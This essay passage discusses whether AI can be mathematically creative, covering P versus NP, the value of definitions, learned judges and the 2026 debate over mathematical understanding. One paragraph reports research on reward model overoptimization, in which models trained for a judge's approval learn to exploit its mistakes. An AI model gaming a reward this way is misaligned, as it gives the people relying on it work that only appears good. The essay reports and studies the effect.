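A machine could thus prove P ≠ NP and then fail on a formula that someone constructed from its own program. This is no more contradictory than a mathematician proving a great theorem and then getting stuck on another problem.

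If an AI proved that P ≠ NP, it would have proved, in Wigderson's interpretation, that creativity cannot be automated. Its proof would also be one of the most creative pieces of mathematics ever produced, in the ordinary sense of the word. Both descriptions could be correct, because Wigderson uses "creativity" to mean the ability to find every solution that is easy to check, and the AI would have found only one. If human minds are efficient programs, the theorem would apply to them too.

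## Creativity that no proof checker can judge

Wigderson's interpretation covers only creative work whose results are easy to check. Before anyone can look for a proof, somebody has to ask the question and define its terms. Afterwards, somebody has to explain the answer and see where else the idea applies.

In his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, gives an example from his own career. He is known largely for proving the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem in his field. But he is prouder of Definition 9.3 in an earlier preprint that he never submitted to a journal. Without that definition, he could not have found the proof. The same preprint contains a Theorem 0.5 that he knew was true and easy to prove as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was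 sensing that something like it should exist and finding a framework in which he could state it simply.

Bessis quotes a similar remark by Peter Scholze, who in 2018 won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Scholze needed several months to find a good name for one of his concepts, and another two or three years to find the correct definition. The proofs in the resulting paper were by far the easier part.

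### The missing checker

Deciding whether a statement S has a proof of at most n symbols is an NP problem, because a program can quickly check a proposed proof. Mathematicians have never agreed on a test that a program could run to judge answers to the question "What is a good definition of dimension?" Until someone specifies which answers count as correct, that question is not a computational problem, so complexity theory doesn't rank it as harder or easier than the problems in NP. Settling P versus NP either way would therefore not tell us whether a program could have thought up group theory.

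P versus NP is relevant to finding some definitions, because a proof may introduce its own. A program that found every short proof would also find the definitions those proofs need, but it would not determine whether a definition had any value beyond the theorem being proved.

### A definition that solves a puzzle

In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a puzzle as a tough test for theorem provers. A chessboard is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighboring squares, cover the remaining 62?

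Every attempt to cover the puzzle's board fails, even though the full board has 12,988,816 coverings. These failures don't prove that a covering is impossible. One can write the puzzle as a SAT formula, but Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved in 2001 that resolution proofs of its unsatisfiability grow exponentially with the side of the board.

A definition makes the problem easy. Number the rows and columns from 1 to 8, and call a square dark if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and light otherwise. Neighboring squares differ in color, so every domino covers one dark square and one light one. The missing corners, (1, 1) and (8, 8), are both dark. That leaves 30 dark squares and 32 light ones, but 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, so no covering exists. A real chessboard already has these colors, but the puzzle doesn't mention them, so a prover given only the rules has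 to invent them.

A program that scored this definition by how much it shortens the proof would give it almost no credit, because the proof could replace the word "dark" with "the row and column numbers add up to an even number" each time and be only slightly longer. To give credit for the idea, the program would have to compare the proof with proofs that don't use the idea at all, so it would have to recognize the idea whatever form it took. It would then have to establish that none of those other proofs is short, and nobody knows a general kind of short certificate for such a claim.

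We could instead measure how much faster a particular prover solves the puzzle when it has the definition. That is easy to do, but the score would depend on the prover, since one that already looks for ways to split the squares into two groups would gain almost nothing from the definition.

A third measure is how many other problems the definition solves. There are 2,016 ways to remove two squares from a chessboard. In 992 of them the squares have the same color, and the argument above shows that no covering exists. In the other 1,024 a covering always exists, as Ralph Gomory proved, so the colors settle every case. They don't settle every case when four squares are missing. If we remove both neighbors of a dark corner and two dark squares elsewhere, 30 squares of each color remain, but no domino can cover the corner. The score therefore depends on which puzzles we include. It also leaves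 out the main reason mathematicians like the argument. The same trick of finding a quantity that every allowed move keeps in balance works on problems that have nothing to do with dominoes, and a checker can test the definition only on problems that somebody has already thought of.

### Learning taste from people or from results

Perhaps a program could learn to judge as mathematicians do, without anyone having to write down a test. We could show mathematicians many pairs of definitions, ask which in each pair they prefer, and train a model to predict their answers. Developers already use language models as judges in training. In *What is creativity?*, an essay from the summer of 2026, Aschieri sees the beginnings of recursive self-improvement in this, because a model's own intelligence now helps determine what it learns.

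A trained judge is a program, so we can efficiently check whether it rates a short definition above 90. P versus NP therefore applies to the problem of finding such a definition, but mathematicians might not want the definitions that score well. Suppose that one candidate in a million is good, and that the judge approves every good candidate and one in a thousand of the bad ones. It will approve about 1,001 of a million candidates, and only one of those will be good. Lean, by contrast, can sift through millions of attempted proofs because it almost never accepts an invalid one.

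Training against the judge makes the problem worse, because a model rewarded for approval will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one model's ratings in place of human preferences and trained other models to imitate those ratings. When they optimized a chatbot's answers against one of these imitators, the original model's ratings of the answers first rose and then fell. They did not test mathematical definitions, but there is no obvious reason definitions should be safer.

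Usefulness is harder to fake. Developers could reward a definition when it leads to proofs of theorems that other people have stated, and use Lean to check the proofs. Aschieri doubts that current training would encourage this. If a model takes 10,000 steps to build a new framework, he argues, those steps count as useless under standard rewards because they have not yet solved any part of the problem. He is too pessimistic about frameworks that help with the problem at hand, because reinforcement learning can make every step of a successful attempt more likely, including the definitions. His objection is stronger for concepts that help only with other problems, perhaps much later.

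His own example, the history of linear algebra, shows how much later that can be. Leibniz and Cramer used arrays of coefficients to solve systems of equations in the 17th and 18th centuries, but mathematicians such as Cayley and Sylvester began to treat the arrays as objects that can be multiplied together only in the mid-19th century. In 1844 Hermann Grassmann published a general theory of dimension and linear independence. Mathematicians mostly ignored it until Giuseppe Peano used it in 1888 for the modern definition of a vector space. A training system that rewarded usefulness over the first 40 years would have given Grassmann almost no reward, and neither would a judge trained on his contemporaries' opinions.

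Aschieri also raises an objection to his own view. Doctoral students learn on ordinary problems too, and many have their first deep ideas only when they get years to work on something. Models that run for weeks or months might develop the same way, though he thinks their lack of lasting memory could prevent it.

### Questions and concepts from machines

Programs generated conjectures that mathematicians found worth investigating long before language models existed. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that compared numerical properties of networks and produced inequalities that held in all its examples. For a connected network of friendships, one of these conjectures is that the average number of steps between two people is at most the size of the largest group in which no two people are friends. In a chain of four people, for example, the average is 10/6 and the largest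 such group has two members. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

Machine-made definitions have a weaker record. In the late 1990s Simon Colton's program HR produced a definition of whole numbers that are divisible by the number of their divisors, such as 12, which has six. Two mathematicians had already defined the same numbers in 1990. In 2021 DeepMind and a group of mathematicians trained a neural network to predict one property of knots from several others, then examined which ones it relied on. This led to the concept of a knot's "natural slope" and a theorem about it, but the network only helped identify the relevant properties, and the mathematicians wrote the definition.

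Even the person who thought of a concept can find it hard to tell whether it is new. Bessis discovered that his Definition 9.3 was essentially equivalent to a known construction in a distant branch of algebra. He calls the results that would follow from connecting ideas already in the literature "the Overhang", and he expects it to be gigantic because a mathematician typically reads less than 0.1% of published papers. Language models are well placed to find these results. A model that found his definition by noticing its resemblance to the known construction would have solved the same problem, and it is not clear that it would deserve less credit.

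In February 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, compared human and AI solutions to the First Proof questions in an essay called *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Bessis, that the human authors often invented useful objects and terminology, while the models "usually just plow ahead". Six months later, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) reported that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, but predicted that one would, probably "sooner rather than later". One of September's results also relied heavily on human ideas. Buckmaster, announcing a breakdown result he had obtained with Alpöge for a simpler set of fluid equations, gave considerable credit to ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, as Guillen notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026).

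The new code in the Unique Games proof and the counterpart of multiplicity that Claude suggested for the Riemann hypothesis are better candidates. Both are more than the result of a search through known techniques, and experts can explain their purpose. But a good construction in one proof is not yet a theory. Cayley's matrices became important because people kept finding uses for them, and nobody has had time to look for more uses for these ideas, which are a few weeks old.

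Building a theory also involves rewriting what is already known. Early in 2026 the startup Math Inc produced a 200,000-line Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. It was correct, but Mathlib's maintainers were unhappy with it. Bessis quotes Alex Kontorovich's term for what was missing, "canonization", which means turning a single formalization into general definitions and lemmas that fit the rest of the library. This can change the definitions and sometimes the theorem. In April Bessis thought the best models could barely do it. People and models together can now simplify a huge proof very quickly, as they did in November when they cut the Riemann hypothesis proof to 76,000 lines, but a shorter proof does not necessarily have reusable definitions.

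Working mathematicians notice the unevenness too. In late October, dynomight (2026) estimated in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* that AI raised productivity by about 50%, because it was good at some parts of the work and still pretty bad at others. At that rate, a three-day job takes two days, so if AI did its share instantly, that share was only a third of the job.

### Understanding as the product of mathematics

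Even if machines learn to build theories, the claim that theorems were never the point of mathematics would survive. Bessis takes it from William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982 and wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding". Bessis thinks theorems were a good way to measure progress only because people find them so hard to prove. Someone who solved a famous conjecture had almost certainly come up with a new concept on the way. A machine might solve one without doing so, and then the theorem would no longer be a sign of new concepts.

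Twenty-five Fields medallists made much the same argument in September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Tao, one of the signatories, published their declaration on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, other mathematicians would discuss and simplify a solution for years, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that AI companies will produce answers too quickly for this to happen, and that people will no longer learn what they used to learn by looking for the answers themselves.

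Timothy Gowers has a good example of such learning, although he did not sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Differences of those: 12, 18, 24
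- And again: 6, 6

He found that nth powers always end in a constant row this way, and that the constant is n! (here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). That afternoon's work got him no closer to Fermat's theorem and would have earned no credit under a proof checker, but it helped him understand difference sequences much better when he later learned about them at school.

Gowers declined to sign because he doesn't think all mathematicians have the same goal. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, want to understand so that they can solve problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example,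 runs to thousands of pages that no individual can completely absorb. He thinks mathematicians can use machine proofs in the same way.

That works as long as somebody knows which theorem to ask for. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding can't be separated from usefulness, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. This gives even someone who cares only about applications a reason to want understanding. It doesn't show that the understanding has to be human, since a machine that understood the application might ask the right question itself.

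The argument from Thurston thus gives people a reason to keep doing mathematics, but it is not evidence that they have an ability machines lack. Bessis remarks that we still go to the gym although industrial robots are much stronger than us. Nobody concludes from this that people have a kind of strength no machine could have.

### The charge of shifting definitions

One of Aschieri's readers accuses skeptics of redefining creativity as whatever machines can't yet do, and predicts that they will never stop. One might suspect mathematicians of this if they began to say that creativity lies outside proving theorems only after machines had learned to prove them. Bessis admits that his own view sounds like "an all-too-convenient excuse".

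The suspicion is easier to judge if we ask when each author adopted the view and what might change it:

| Author | Earlier record | What would change the view |
|---|---|---|
| Bessis | Defended it in a book written about five years before his 2026 essay | He names no test, but expects machines eventually to surpass people at every part of mathematics |
| The 25 Fields medallists | The declaration refers to no earlier statement of theirs, though Tao published a long list of kinds of good mathematics in 2007 | The declaration names no test |
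| Aschieri | Drew his distinction before the AI results of summer 2026 | Models that create new and important concepts by the end of 2027 |
| Litt | Bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal | He conceded the bet in August 2026 |

Thurston wrote his essay more than 30 years ago, so his view is not a reaction to AI. Gowers also described his range of attitudes about 25 years ago. Drawing on Thurston's essay, Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, proposes redefining "mathematician" as someone who strives to understand how people understand mathematics.

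The profession as a whole has a worse record. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy called exposition "work for second-rate minds", and Bessis says that colleagues who complained about this attitude in private seldom did so in public. In his essay in Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan points out that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He writes that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, thinks that mathematicians had never made their fundamental purpose clear, even to themselves. So the idea is old, but many mathematicians began to insist on it only when they no longer did well by the old measure.

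In April Bessis urged them to speak up before it was too late. He imagined a company spending billions of dollars on a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, after which anyone who objected that theorems weren't the point would look like a sore loser. He didn't expect exactly this to happen. Seven months later, the real proof had more than 16 million lines.

Aschieri used to distinguish mechanical intelligence, which solves problems with concepts already found in the question or the literature, from creative intelligence, which produces new concepts. After AI settled three old conjectures, he renamed them analytic and synthetic intelligence because "mechanical" now seemed dismissive. He kept the same distinction, so he didn't redefine creativity to exclude what AI had done, but he conceded that the analytic work machines do takes originality. One weakness of his test for 2027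 is that he doesn't explain who will decide whether a concept is new and important. The deadline is also so short that Grassmann would have failed such a test.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that anyone judging a paper as a human contribution should subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and count only what is left. This may be a sensible way to award credit for new papers, but it would be absurd as a definition of creativity. Any chatbot can reproduce Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and that doesn't make Euclid less creative.

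Forecasts that certain tasks will stay human are the most open to the charge. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) quotes a British academy's statement that human expertise will remain essential for tasks such as identifying promising questions and "providing key ideas". Within a month, Alpöge credited Claude with key ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Litt (2026) makes no such forecast in *A beginning for mathematics*. He grants that AI systems "arguably" still lag behind people at building theories, asking questions and explaining. But he thinks it would be unwise to reorganize the profession around these skills, since models improve much faster than universities can adapt. He prefers to plan for machines that are better than people at all three. Such machines might ask the deepest questions and write beautiful explanations of the answers, but people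 would still have to read the explanations to understand them.
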